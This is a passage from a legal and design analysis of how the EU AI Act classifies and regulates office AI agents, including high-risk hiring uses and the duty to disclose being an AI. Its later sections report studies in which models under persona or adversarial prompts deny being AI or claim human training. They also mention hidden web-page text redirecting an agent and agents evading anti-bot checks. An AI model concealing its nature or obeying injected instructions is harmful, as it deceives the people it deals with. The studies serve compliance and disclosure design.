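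The literal reading fits the text best, but under it a firm could sell its agent to a thousand recruitment agencies and stay outside the high-risk category as long as its documents never mentioned hiring. Market surveillance authorities would be unlikely to accept that. They might not need paragraph 12 to reject it, because Article 3(12) also counts sales materials and statements, which would include what the firm's salespeople told the agencies.

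In April 2026, a month before the draft, Nannini and colleagues advised agent providers to ask what customers will use the agent for and which uses are reasonably foreseeable. A provider of a general platform can then restrict the agent's purpose, both in its contracts and technically, or design for the strictest category it can foresee. They warn that if it does neither, a customer's high-risk use may "retroactively" give it the duties of a high-risk provider. The practical advice is sound, but the retroactive part is legally doubtful, because the provider classifies the agent when it puts it on the market and a customer's later request can't change what the provider intended then. The request could still be evidence of what the provider should have expected.

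Gardhouse and colleagues build on a June 2025 report by The Future Society, a think tank where two of them work. Their reading protects job applicants best, because it makes someone with access to the agent's design responsible before any CVs arrive. It also has the biggest drawback, since an agent sold for "whatever the office needs" would be high-risk for every customer, even a florist who uses it only to order ribbon. The European Commission says the high-risk rules target a limited set of uses, which would no longer be true if they covered most general assistants.

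Under the default reading, a customer who might one day need to hire somebody is, strangely, legally better off with a vaguely advertised agent than with a carefully limited one. If the agent was already high-risk when the firm sold it, the property manager doesn't change its purpose by having it rank job applicants, and so remains a deployer, with lighter duties than a provider. If the firm carefully ruled out hiring, the same request may make the manager the provider.

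A provider should plan for paragraph 12 all the same. Secure Privacy expects market surveillance authorities to start from the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them will need written reasons. The Court of Justice may prefer something closer to the literal reading, but the provider won't know that until someone has litigated the question.

### One decision, several agents

Suppose the manager divides the hiring among three agents. One turns the CVs into a table, another checks references and marks each file complete or incomplete, and the third invites everyone with a complete file to an interview. None of them ranks the candidates, but together they determine who gets an interview.

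The Act's risk categories apply to systems, so the provider classifies the system rather than the model underneath the three agents. The European Commission proposes to assess several AI systems as one if they form part of a more complex system and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. The draft extends this to agentic systems that work through linked actions, if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. A part of the combined system loses any exemption it would have had on its own.

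A part can stay outside the high-risk classification if it is separable and doesn't affect the hiring decision. The agent that e-mails directions to the successful applicant would meet both conditions. The reference checker would affect the decision, because applicants it marks "incomplete" aren't invited.

This approach closes a loophole, but the draft states it inconsistently. Another passage withholds the exception from any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating that the combined system must serve a high-risk purpose. Read alone, this passage could deny the exception to a harmless interview scheduler just because an agent calls it. The passage also cites a paragraph about natural persons, but the drafters probably meant to cite the one about complex systems, with its limits.

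The rule also leaves open who is responsible for the combination. If the manager buys the three agents from three vendors and connects them for hiring, the manager is the obvious candidate because they configured the agents for that purpose. Responsibility is much harder to assign when an agent chooses the others without human input. For example, the manager might ask one agent to fill the post, and that agent might find a reference-checking service and a scheduling agent online, forming a combined system that exists only for an afternoon.

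Nannini and colleagues propose that providers start with a complete inventory of the agent's outside actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, rather than with its architecture. Each action would get a risk profile based on the kind of decision and business process it belongs to, and that profile would determine how closely a person had to supervise it. For example, the agent might need approval to send an applicant a rejection but not to send a plumber a reminder. This is a better way to run an agent than using one label for everything it does, but it can't replace the legal classification, because Article 6 classifies the system, not its individual actions.

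### New tools, memory and habits

An agent's category can also change after sale. The Act deals with this partly through its rules on "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, which is the check a high-risk system must pass before sale. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. An office agent that isn't high-risk has never had a conformity assessment, so the definition doesn't fit it. Its category depends instead on whether a change gives it a high-risk purpose.

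A new tool doesn't by itself extend an agent's intended purpose. If the software firm adds a connection to a recruitment database and announces it to customers, it has extended that purpose to hiring. If the manager gives the agent access to a shared folder that happens to contain CVs, the agent can do more, but its intended purpose hasn't changed.

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change to agents that are already high-risk. Choosing among tools in a documented catalogue, learning from the current conversation and looking up documents are not substantial modifications if the provider foresaw, tested and recorded them. Updating the model's weights from customers' data after sale may well be a substantial modification if the original assessment didn't cover it. The third kind, behaviour that emerges in use, is the hardest to classify. For example, an agent might combine tools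 in a way nobody expected, or build up a memory over months that gradually changes how it works.

An agent's memory could change how it ranks job applicants even if nobody changes its code or model. For example, an agent assessed for this use might remember which candidates the manager picked and start to prefer people like them. Stored memory is probably best treated as part of the system once it alters results from one task to the next. One could argue that the system hasn't changed and has only received new input, as every AI system does, but then a provider could put anything into memory and never have to reassess.

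Older product-safety guidance doesn't settle whether an agent's drift counts as a substantial modification. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding manual on EU product rules, treats a software update as a substantial modification if it meets three conditions. The update must change the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the first risk assessment didn't anticipate. It must also change the nature of the hazard or raise the risk, and someone must then supply the changed product or put it into service. This test suits a new version released on a particular day, but is hard to apply to an agent that drifts, because there is no single day on which it changes.

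The paper proposes that the provider save a dated copy of the agent's tools, memory and operating rules at regular intervals, compare the agent's behaviour with what the original assessment covered, and reassess it when the difference passes a set limit. It concludes that a high-risk agent can't lawfully go on the EU market if nobody can trace its drift, and it describes this as the current legal position. The AI Omnibus has since postponed that position to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment. The delay doesn't affect the reasoning, because a provider that can't tell whether its agent still behaves as assessed can't show that it meets the requirements.

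### Block, warn or accept

The software firm can make its agent refuse to score, rank or filter people for jobs. The draft doesn't require such a technical block, since paragraph 12 covers how the provider describes its product. But a block makes the description believable and weakens any argument that hiring is a feasible use.

A blocked task can be hard to recognise from the instruction. "Rank these applicants" is clear, but an agent told to "fill the caretaker's job by Friday" has to notice partway through that it is about to choose between applicants. A block broad enough to cover this case may also stop the agent from choosing a plumber. The firm can still let the agent book interviews and acknowledge applications if it documents why those tasks qualify for the exception.

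A simpler option is for the agent to warn the manager that it isn't meant for assessing job applicants, then carry on if the manager insists. This would probably protect the firm under paragraph 12 if everything else it published was consistent with the warning, though the limit looks less serious if the agent ranks applicants whenever someone clicks "continue". The warning does little for the applicants or the manager. The manager may become the provider of a high-risk system by clicking, and a good warning would at least mention this.

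The firm can instead accept the high-risk duties, which include risk management, logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Some of these fit agents badly. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that accuracy presupposes a clear standard of right and wrong answers, which many agent tasks lack. For example, there is no correct order for five applicants to a caretaker's job. The technical standards in preparation may not solve this, since The Future Society concluded that they "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents", as Nannini and colleagues report. If the remaining risk would otherwise be too high, Nannini and colleagues would require that a person be able to step in before an agent takes an action that can't be undone, such as sending a rejection.

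Few small firms will want to do all this for an agent that mostly chases invoices. It is more realistic to sell the hiring function as a separate product that meets the high-risk requirements, and to keep it out of the office agent. The two products must also operate separately. If the office agent passes applications to the hiring product and then writes to the highest-ranked candidates, both are serving one hiring decision, and under the draft the firm would have to assess them as a single high-risk system.

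## Telling people they are dealing with an agent

The software firm must design the office agent, whatever its risk category, so that people learn they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious or the law authorises the system for fighting crime. The European Commission, drawing on Recital 132 of the Act, explains that people need this information to make informed decisions about a system's output and to avoid relying on it too much. For example, a plumber who knows that software is negotiating the call-out fee might ask for a human to confirm the order before setting off.

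### The four elements

Paragraph 30 of the Transparency Guidelines lists four elements that must be present: the product must be an AI system, it must be intended to interact, the interaction must be direct, and it must be with a natural person. The first element excludes simple automation such as an out-of-office reply, but an agent built on a general-purpose model meets it easily.

Interaction means a two-way exchange of information or actions with "a genuine conversational or responsive character". One question and one answer are enough, and the AI system can start the exchange. An e-mail asking a plumber for a quote qualifies, because the agent can read the reply and respond to it. It is less clear whether a notice about the hot water qualifies if the agent sends it to tenants from a no-reply address. The European Commission counts AI content that elicits a human response as interaction,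 and this notice doesn't ask for one. The firm would gain little by leaving out the disclosure, though, since an agent that always discloses is easier to build than one that has to recognise exceptions.

Direct interaction usually takes place in real time or close to it, and it includes writing and sending messages. It doesn't include a customer service employee using an AI tool to help write replies, because the customer is dealing with the employee. But the possibility of human review isn't enough to remove the duty under Article 50(1). Otherwise the software firm could avoid it by giving the property manager a "pause" button that is never used.

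The natural person can be the agent's user or anyone else it deals with, including someone acting for a company. An e-mail to a plumbing company's general address therefore counts if a person is likely to read it. The duty doesn't cover calls between programs if their output isn't intended to reach a person.

### What paragraph 31 requires of agents

Paragraph 31 of the European Commission's guidelines covers agents that can interact with the people instructing them, or with others while carrying out a task. The examples, which include making bookings, managing correspondence, negotiating contracts and buying things, come close to describing the boiler repair.

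The provider must design such an agent to disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. The Commission reasons that people need to know where a message comes from, who gave the agent its authority, and who is accountable for what it does. In the boiler repair, the principal is the property manager's company. The agent probably doesn't have to name the employee who typed the instruction, since the Commission treats the company, rather than its staff, as the deployer. Introducing itself only by its product name is not enough, because the plumber would then know who made the agent but not who will pay the bill.

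A provider often can't predict when its agent will deal with a human. The office agent might fill in a contact form on a plumber's website without knowing whether a person or a program will read it. If the provider can't reliably predict these encounters before release, the agent should say that it is an agent wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely.

The Commission wants the provider to build this disclosure into the agent's architecture and also to instruct the agent to make it. The instruction matters because code that adds a fixed notice to e-mails and calls may miss messages sent through a contact form or the "message to the driver" box on an order for spare parts. A price check on a supplier's website needs no notice, because nobody is likely to read it as a message.

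Under paragraph 31, the agent should also tell the person instructing it that they are dealing with an AI agent. It should do this at every new interaction and at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back. These include steps where the agent relies on output from another AI system instead of a person.

Suppose a plumbing company's AI booking system quotes €480 for a new pump. A literal reading of paragraph 31 only requires the office agent to remind the manager that it is an AI, which the manager already knows. It would be more useful for the agent to say, "The price of €480 comes from the plumbing company's AI system, and no person there has confirmed it. Shall I accept?"

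### From the May draft to the adopted text

Much of this is new since the European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* for consultation in May 2026. The draft covered agents in three sentences, in its paragraph 28.

| | May draft, paragraph 28 | July text, paragraph 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Those designed to interact with their users and potentially with others | Those capable of interacting with their users or with others |
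| What the agent discloses | That it is an AI agent | That it is artificial, and for whom it acts |
| Contact that the provider can't foresee | The agent has instructions to disclose wherever contact is likely | The agent's architecture and instructions make it disclose wherever contact is reasonably likely |
| Reminders to the user | Not mentioned | At key steps and at every new interaction |
| Several agents working together | Not mentioned | Included where one of them deals directly with people |

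*Part 1*, an analysis of the draft by the law firm William Fry, concludes that even the short version expanded the duty from cases where contact with a person is certain to cases where it is plausible. This slightly overstates the change, because the draft required disclosure only where contact was "likely". A duty that applied only when contact was certain would be almost useless for an agent that decides for itself whom to write to.

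William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* describes the July text as a "decisively agentic reading" of Article 50(1). Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) also highlights the specific wording on agents as one of the updates. Both law firms say agents "must" name the principal, and neither asks whether the Act supports this duty.

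The adopted version probably contains the same paragraph 31 as the July text, because only the translations delayed its adoption and the European Commission's download page has no mention of a revision. A provider that quotes paragraph 31 in its records should still take the wording from the Official Journal.

### Whether the Act requires an agent to name its principal

Article 50(1) requires providers to inform people that they are interacting with an AI system, but it doesn't mention the person the system acts for. The duty to name that person therefore rests on the Commission's interpretation, and a provider that doesn't name them breaks the law only if the courts agree with the Commission.

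The rule's purpose supports the Commission's position. The Commission's guidelines list impersonation, deception and fraud among the risks that the transparency duties should reduce. A visitor who learns that the chatbot on a company's website is an AI already knows whose chatbot it is, but an e-mail from an agent may not show whom the agent is acting for. If an agent e-mails a plumber to order work and states only that an AI wrote the message, the plumber can't tell who is ordering the work or whom to call if the address is wrong, and arguably can't make an informed decision without that information.

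The wording of the Act, and much of what the Commission has written about it, suggests that the notice need not identify the agent's principal. Paragraph 35 of the guidelines, on what a notice must contain, mentions only the "artificial, non-human nature" of the other party. The Commission's answers to common questions name agents among the systems that Article 50(1) covers but don't mention their principals. In the same answers, the Commission reads Article 50(3) narrowly. A business that uses emotion recognition must tell people that the system is operating, but not for what purpose. Article 50(1) is just as brief, so it is hard to see why it should contain an unwritten second requirement.

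Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, also leaves out the principal. Its explanation of Article 50(1), *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, confirms that the duty covers agents, but none of its sample notices names a principal. This doesn't show that AKOS rejects the Commission's reading, but a business that followed only this explanation wouldn't know about the requirement.

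Article 50(1) is also an odd place for a duty to name an agent's principal, because it binds only the provider. The provider knows that it has built an AI system, but not on whose behalf each customer will use it. It can require the customer to enter the principal's name before the agent contacts anyone, but it can't easily check that the name is true. If lawmakers had wanted agents to name their principals, they would probably have placed at least part of the duty on deployers.

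Some people also have good reasons to stay anonymous. A tenant might have an agent ask about other flats without wanting the current landlord to find out. Human intermediaries can often act for a client they don't name, and nothing in Article 50(1) suggests lawmakers meant to stop software from doing the same. Businesses had little chance to raise such points with the Commission, because the draft it consulted them on didn't include the duty.

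A court would probably not uphold a fine against a provider whose agent clearly disclosed that it was an AI but did not disclose its principal. Fines need a clear legal basis, and a careful reader of Article 50(1) would not find a duty to disclose the principal there. The Commission's argument from purpose is a good reason to amend the Act, but a weaker one for reading that duty into the current text.

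The software firm should still set its agent to name the principal by default. William Fry expects the guidelines to shape, from the start, what supervisors look for, and an honest business loses almost nothing by giving its name to a plumber it wants to hire. For private users with a reason for discretion, the firm could offer the wording "an AI agent acting for a private client". That wording meets Article 50(1) as written, though it doesn't fully meet paragraph 31.

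Paragraph 31 also extends the Act by covering agents that are "capable" of interacting directly with people, while Article 50(1) covers systems "intended" to do so. This makes no difference to an office agent that comes with a mailbox and a phone line, because its provider clearly intends it to contact people. It could matter for a research agent that is sold only for reading websites and writing summaries but could post a comment if it came across a form. Such an agent is arguably outside Article 50(1) and inside paragraph 31. Its provider can avoid the dispute by preventing it from submitting forms.

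### When the interaction is obvious

A provider does not need to tell people they are dealing with an AI system if this would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This standard comes from EU consumer law's description of the average consumer. The European Commission expects the provider to identify the people the system is intended or reasonably likely to deal with, then consider what an average member of that audience would notice in the circumstances. It also expects the provider to be able to demonstrate the result.

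The Commission limits the exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". People who know AI agents exist may still fail to recognise one, so general awareness isn't enough. A provider also can't rely on the exception if the system is open to a general public that includes children, elderly people or others to whom it would be less obvious that they are dealing with AI. The May draft listed similar factors but didn't contain the "almost no doubt" test.

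The exception may well cover the agent's user. One of the Commission's examples is an internal assistant for properly trained staff who understand AI and know that they are using it. The property manager's employees would fit this example if they had the training and opened the agent in a clearly named AI application. A new temporary worker who receives messages in the team chat from the agent under the name "Anna" might not fit it.

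This is difficult to reconcile with the reminders in paragraph 31. If it is obvious to users that they are dealing with an agent, Article 50(1) doesn't require a first notice, let alone a reminder when the agent asks for authorisation. The reminders make more sense as a way to keep users in control of what the agent does, a reason the Commission gives elsewhere for repeating a notice. They are good design, but Article 50(1) provides little basis for them when users already know.

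An outside person has none of the user's context. The plumber didn't choose the agent, has never seen its application, and receives an ordinary-looking e-mail about a boiler. Professional knowledge of boilers doesn't help anyone recognise AI-generated text. A robotic voice makes a phone call more obviously artificial, but the firm can't predict who will answer or how well they will hear it. The firm should therefore treat the exception as unavailable for outside persons in all but unusual settings. AKOS gives the example of a specialist technical conference where the audience clearly understands that it is communicating with an AI system.

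#### The coding assistant that writes to a stranger

Another of the Commission's examples of obvious interaction is a coding assistant available only to professional developers. These developers have no reason to expect a human and can easily recognise that an AI system generated the suggestions. The Commission also lists coding agents among the systems that Article 50(1) covers. This is consistent with the example, because a system can be covered by the duty and still be exempt from it towards some of the people it deals with.

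Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to fix a fault, and the agent traces it to a free software library that a volunteer maintains. The agent writes to the volunteer to report the fault and ask for a change. The volunteer must still be told that they are dealing with an agent, even if they are also a professional developer. The exception depends on the circumstances as well as on expertise, and someone who receives a well-written fault report has good reason to think that a person wrote it.

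Even if the provider offers its system only to professionals, the exception doesn't cover the message to the volunteer, who received it without ever having access to the system. The Commission also requires providers to consider everyone the system is reasonably likely to deal with, which includes strangers if the agent can post messages. The agent should therefore begin its message with something like "I am an AI coding agent working for" and the name of the developer or company. It can leave out the notice when it suggests code to the developer who started it.

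#### Criminal investigations

The other exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, with safeguards for other people's rights. An undercover AI agent would be of little use to the police if it had to disclose itself. The exception doesn't apply to systems that the public can use to report crimes, such as a police chatbot or a bank's fraud hotline. It also doesn't cover a system's other work, so a police agent must disclose itself when it answers ordinary enquiries.

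The May draft extended the exception to private bodies such as banks and security companies if the law authorised their use of the system. The July text mentions only public authorities. The property manager certainly can't use the exception to have an agent question tenants about a stolen bicycle without telling them it is an AI.

### Wording, position and timing

Article 50(5) requires the information to be clear and distinguishable, and to reach people no later than their first interaction with the system. It must also meet whatever accessibility rules already apply to the product, for example so that blind people can perceive it. According to the European Commission, information is clear if people can notice and understand it, and distinguishable if they can easily tell it apart from what surrounds it. The provider can choose the technique, but none of the following is sufficient alone:

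- a statement in the terms and conditions, in the documentation or behind a link;
- a machine-readable mark that people can't perceive during the interaction;
- an ambiguous word such as "assistant", or a human-like name or picture that may mislead people;
- a general notice such as "Services on this website use AI";
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs", which refers to large language models without explaining what that means for the reader;
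- a tone or other sound without words.

"This is an AI-powered assistant" is acceptable because "AI-powered" clarifies the word "assistant", which could also describe a human. The Commission's example e-mail has the AI label at the top. A line in small grey type below the signature and the company's registration number would be a poor substitute, since many people stop reading before they reach it. The notice should also be in the language of the message, because someone who receives an e-mail in Polish may not understand an English disclosure.

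In most cases, one prominent notice before the agent first interacts with each person is likely to be enough. The duty begins again with each new person, so an agent that has identified itself to a receptionist must do so again when the receptionist passes the phone to the plumber. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission expects a notice at the start of each interactive session. E-mail correspondence has no clear sessions, so the easiest solution is to put a one-line notice at the top of every message, which also informs anyone who joins later.

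Reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier situations. The Commission's examples include dealings with vulnerable people, conversations that may lead to emotional attachment, advice on money, law or health, and complaints handling, which could include an agent that answers tenants' complaints for a property manager. If there are too many notices, however, people can stop noticing them. AKOS favours more reminders than the Commission does. It recommends that providers repeat the notice several times during use, especially for vulnerable people.

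The agent must also disclose what it is when someone asks, or when the conversation suggests that someone is confused about it. The July text requires this, whereas the May draft only encouraged it. A fixed notice can't satisfy this requirement. For example, if a plumber asks halfway through a call, "Are you in the office tomorrow?", the agent needs to recognise that the plumber may have mistaken it for a person and correct the misunderstanding.

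### The boiler repair, contact by contact

In this example, the property manager trades as Elmhurst Lettings, and the agent has permission to contact plumbers and answer tenants. The sample notices name the principal, as paragraph 31 requires.

#### An e-mail to a plumber

The recipient must be told that the message comes from an AI agent, because the agent writes directly to a person who can reply and nothing about the message makes its origin obvious. The first line could read "This e-mail comes from an AI agent acting for Elmhurst Lettings." Signing the message "Anna, virtual assistant" would not be enough, since some human assistants who work from home use the same title.

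If the plumbing company has its own AI system to sort its e-mail, and that system handles the message without human involvement, no person has interacted with the office agent. But the firm can't know this in advance, and a human is reasonably likely to read the message, so it should include the notice anyway. Marking the message's text in a machine-readable form is a separate duty.

#### A phone call

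The agent must say that it is an AI at the start of the call, before it describes the fault or asks about prices. It could begin, "Hello, this is an AI agent calling for Elmhurst Lettings about a broken boiler." A beep or a slightly metallic voice would not be enough. If the call reaches voicemail, the agent should leave the same introduction, because it is asking for a response and this may be its first contact with the plumber.

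In a short call, the agent doesn't need to identify itself again unless the plumber asks or seems confused. The Commission recommends reminders in longer calls where appropriate, particularly after an interruption or when the AI system's role changes. If the agent starts by asking about a repair and then, after ten minutes on hold, disputes an old invoice, it should identify itself again.

#### A chat on the manager's website

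A tenant opens the chat window on Elmhurst's website to ask when the hot water will be back. The tenant must be told that they are dealing with AI, because the European Commission gives helpdesk chatbots as an example of a case where this is not obvious. A banner about the use of AI on the website is too general. The chat itself could open with "You are chatting with Elmhurst Lettings' AI agent." A small "AI" label beside each reply would also be sensible.

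The Commission considers reminders likely to be necessary when people make complaints, so if the tenant starts to complain, the agent could say, "I'm an AI agent. I can record your complaint and pass it to a member of staff." It should offer this only if it can do it. If an employee takes over and later hands the chat back, the tenant needs to know which replies come from the agent. A message such as "You are now chatting with the AI agent again" would be enough.

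#### A message that a second agent relays

Suppose the office agent sends its request to a plumbing company's booking agent. If the two agents settle on a time without involving anyone, neither has to disclose that it is an AI, because their messages are not intended to reach a person. The office agent should still identify itself as an AI to the manager when it reports the appointment.

The position changes if the booking agent texts the plumber on duty to ask whether Tuesday is possible. Paragraph 31 covers agents that work through other agents in contact with people, but it doesn't explain how the two providers should divide the duty. The booking agent's provider is the natural candidate to make the disclosure in the text message, because its system interacts directly with the plumber. The software firm can help by having its agent identify itself as an AI and name whom it acts for in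 the request. The text could then read: "This is your company's AI booking agent. An AI agent acting for Elmhurst Lettings asks if you can repair a boiler on Tuesday."

If the booking agent drops the second sentence, the plumber still knows that the text comes from an AI but not that another AI made the request. The software firm is unlikely to be liable for this, since it doesn't control the other company's system. Its case would be weaker if its own agent had never identified itself. A written notice can't settle whether one agent can verify another's identity, which is a technical question.

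#### A draft that a human sends

The agent drafts an e-mail asking the plumber for a discount. An employee reads it, changes the price and sends it from her own account. Article 50(1) requires no disclosure, and she can sign her own name, because the plumber is dealing with her and she has used AI as a writing tool.

This applies only if she has properly reviewed the message and is the plumber's main contact. The Commission doesn't specify how thorough her review must be, but an employee who clicks "approve all" on forty unread drafts has hardly reviewed them. The software firm shouldn't design the approval screen to avoid disclosure. To rely on human review, it could show each draft in full and require a separate decision on each.

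If the plumber answers after the employee has gone home and the agent replies on its own, that reply is the agent's first direct interaction with the plumber. The plumber must then be told that they are dealing with an AI agent, even though the correspondence is already under way. The reply should not continue under the employee's name. It could begin, "I am an AI agent acting for Elmhurst Lettings, and I am replying to the e-mail you sent a member of staff." "A member of staff" is safer than "my colleague", which might suggest that the agent is human too.

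## Making disclosure work across services

These notices help only if they reach the plumber every time. The software firm can use ordinary code to add them, and it can also instruct the model to give them. Those instructions usually go in the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before every conversation.

An instruction to disclose covers every channel at once, and the model can adapt the notice to the situation, for instance by giving it in Polish or halfway through a call. But the model may ignore the instruction, or someone may override it. Code adds the same notice to every e-mail, but it works only on channels where the firm has installed it, and it can't detect when a recipient is confused.

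Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, argue in *Disclosure By Design* that disclosure should be built into the model. They say that a business can leave out an on-screen label and that people stop noticing labels, whereas a model's own behaviour carries over to every service that uses it. They want every conversational model to say plainly that it is an AI whenever someone asks directly. It could still play a role, so it might answer yes to "Are you a maths tutor?" but never to "Are you a human?"

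Disclosure on request is not enough by itself for an agent that contacts strangers, because a plumber who suspects nothing won't ask. Gausen and colleagues present it as an addition to labels, not a replacement. The software firm needs both, since the law calls for a notice at the start and an honest answer to anyone who asks later.

### Whether models admit to being AI

Gausen and colleagues ran 7,000 text tests and 42,000 voice tests on a range of models, using three kinds of system prompt. A baseline prompt described a helpful assistant, a role-play prompt gave the model a human identity, such as a woman called Jane, and an adversarial prompt told it not to say it was an AI. With the baseline prompt, models often disclosed that they were AIs at high rates. Disclosure rates dropped substantially in role-play, and adversarial prompts could suppress disclosure almost entirely. Results also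 differed between providers and between text and voice, so a firm that adds a phone line to a text agent can't assume the agent will disclose as reliably in calls.

Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested a case closer to an office agent that poses as an employee. Sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each played four human professionals and also answered under two neutral prompts. Diep ran 50 conversations for each model and prompt, and asked four questions in each conversation, such as how the model had acquired its knowledge. Another model then judged whether each of the 19,200 answers acknowledged being an AI. At least 99.8% did under the neutral prompts, but the average under the professional ones was 36.2%, ranging from 60.1% for a financial adviser to 24.0% for a neurosurgeon. Some models falsely claimed to have had medical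 training.

Diep's questions didn't ask whether the speaker was an AI, so a low score doesn't mean that a model lied that often when asked directly. A second experiment, which used only the neurosurgeon role, is more useful to a builder because it tested the effect of instructions. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised disclosure from 22.7% of answers to 26.2%. Telling the model to answer honestly if asked about its "true nature" raised it to 66.6%, which still left a third of answers without any acknowledgement.

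Direct questions also failed to make models disclose that they were AI in a study of romance scams, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). The researchers told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to keep up a human persona. They then put five challenges to each model, from "Are you a bot?" to a reminder that it is unethical to deceive people, 20 times each in separate sessions. The models did not admit to being AI in any of their 300 answers.

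The companies behind those three models have since released newer ones, which may behave better, and all three studies tested conversations rather than agents carrying out tasks. Even so, the studies give a firm no reason to rely on an instruction alone, especially if its customers can add their own. A property manager who tells the agent to sign as "Anna, lettings office" gives it the kind of role in which models disclosed less often.

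Concealment also happens outside experiments. Gausen and colleagues point to romance scams run with AI and to cloned voices used for financial fraud. A disclosure rule won't stop these criminals, who need their victims to believe they are dealing with a human. A better comparison for the boiler repair is Google's 2018 demonstration of Duplex, a system that booked appointments by phone. Google played recordings in which Duplex called a hair salon and a restaurant, said "um" and paused as a person would, and never told the staff it was a machine. Google meant no harm to the staff, and after criticism it promised to build in a disclosure.

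### How a notice gets lost

Code avoids the risk of a model not following its instructions, but it can fail in other ways. The table lists six ways a notice can fail in the boiler repair, and what the firm or the manager might see in each case.

| Failure | How it happens | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| A form drops the notice | The code covers e-mail and calls, but the agent types straight into a plumber's contact form | The confirmation copy begins with the fault and has no notice |
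| A reply chain buries it | The plumber forwards only the latest message, which has no notice of its own | A colleague who never saw the first message asks to meet the sender at the flat |
| Another instruction overrides it | The manager adds a human persona, or a web page contains hidden text that redirects the agent | The model's own disclosures drop after a change of settings, or on one website |
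| The notice and the message disagree | Code adds "AI agent" at the top, and the model ends with "See you on Tuesday, Anna" | The plumber asks who Anna is |
| A call cuts it off | The recorded introduction plays before the voicemail starts recording | The saved message begins in mid-sentence |
| A second agent doesn't pass it on | The plumbing company's booking agent has fields for the date, address and fault, but none for who is asking | The plumber's text message mentions no other agent and no customer |

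The firm will rarely hear about these failures from the people affected, because a plumber who mistakes the agent for a human won't know to complain. To find them, the firm needs to check the message as it left the system, or a copy that came back, instead of the model's draft.

A sensible design puts one gateway between the agent and the outside world, so that the model can't send anything itself. The gateway adds the notice to each message, checks that it is still there after formatting, and sends the message. On a website, the gateway reads the text boxes before it lets the agent press "submit". If a form has no room for the notice, the agent has to e-mail the plumber instead or ask the manager what to do. For the booking agent, the gateway can put the notice in the free-text field and ask that it be passed on to the plumber word for word.

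The model still handles tasks that need judgement, such as answering "Is this a real person?" and detecting when someone has misunderstood. Gausen and colleagues suggest adding a classifier that detects questions about identity and corrects the model's answer. They want such filters tied closely to the model, because a business could easily remove a separate one. The gateway carries the same risk, so the firm shouldn't give customers a setting that turns it off.

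### What agent makers say they do

Most agent developers have published little about this. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They recorded 45 pieces of information about each from public documents and gave the developers four weeks to send corrections. For 21 of the agents, they found no documented default behaviour for telling users or outsiders that they were dealing with an AI.

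Staufer and colleagues go further and write that most agents do not disclose their AI nature by default. Their evidence doesn't quite show this. They didn't test how the agents behaved, only four developers sent substantive comments, and an agent may identify itself even if its maker never documented this. The count also predates August 2026, when Article 50 began to apply, and some makers may have changed their products since. The missing documentation is still a problem, because a property manager can't choose an agent that discloses it is an AI if its maker doesn't say whether it does.

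The Index also found that platforms for businesses generally leave it to the customer to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. This conflicts with the AI Act when the platform supplies a finished agent. A platform could argue that it supplies only a toolkit, but that argument is weak if its agent works as soon as the customer fills in a template.

Many agents don't disclose themselves to websites either. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents in the Index publish stable technical details that websites can use to recognise them. Six agents send the same kind of identification as an ordinary Chrome browser and connect from home or local internet addresses, which makes them look like human visitors. Browser Use, also in the Index, advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

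### Proving what an agent is and for whom it acts

Even a notice that always arrives is only a claim. A fraudster can write "AI agent acting for Elmhurst Lettings" as easily as Elmhurst can, and order a €2,000 pump at its expense. An agent would need to take four steps to prove the claim to another computer:

1. **It identifies itself.** Every browser or program that requests a web page normally sends a line of text called a user-agent string, which names the software. Anyone can copy this text. A website can also check whether the request comes from an internet address that the agent's maker has published, but this doesn't work if the agent runs on the customer's own computer.
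2. **It signs its requests.** The maker creates two matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent uses the secret key to add a signature to each request, calculated from the parts of the request that it covers. The website checks the signature with the public key. If someone has altered those parts, or signed with a different key, the check fails.
3. **It shows its authority.** A signature from the maker proves which product sent the request, but not which customer it works for. For that, Elmhurst signs a short digital statement, known as a delegated-authority credential. It might state that the agent with a particular key may order repairs for Elmhurst up to €1,000 until 31 January. The agent presents the statement and proves that it holds the key. The recipient checks the limits, the expiry date and whether Elmhurst has withdrawn the authority.
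4. **Someone vouches for the principal.** The plumbing company still has to know that the signature on the statement belongs to the real Elmhurst. A trusted body, such as a business register, can confirm this in a signed electronic attestation, which Elmhurst keeps in a digital wallet.

The standards behind these steps are at very different stages.

| Method | What it can prove | State |
|---|---|---|
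| User-agent string with published internet addresses | The request probably comes from the named product | An old web convention; seven of 30 agents in the Index publish both |
| Signed web requests (HTTP Message Signatures, RFC 9421) | The request comes from the holder of a published key | An internet standard since 2024; only ChatGPT Agent used it in the Index |
| Delegated-authority credentials, for example through OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693) | One party acts for another, within set limits | An internet standard since 2020, but both sides must trust the service that issues the credential |
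| EU Digital Identity Wallets | Who a person is, and facts about them that a trusted body has confirmed | In EU law since 2024; Regulation (EU) 2024/1183 gives member states until the end of 2026 to offer one |
| European Business Wallets | The same for companies | A Commission proposal from November 2025, and still only proposed in July 2026 |

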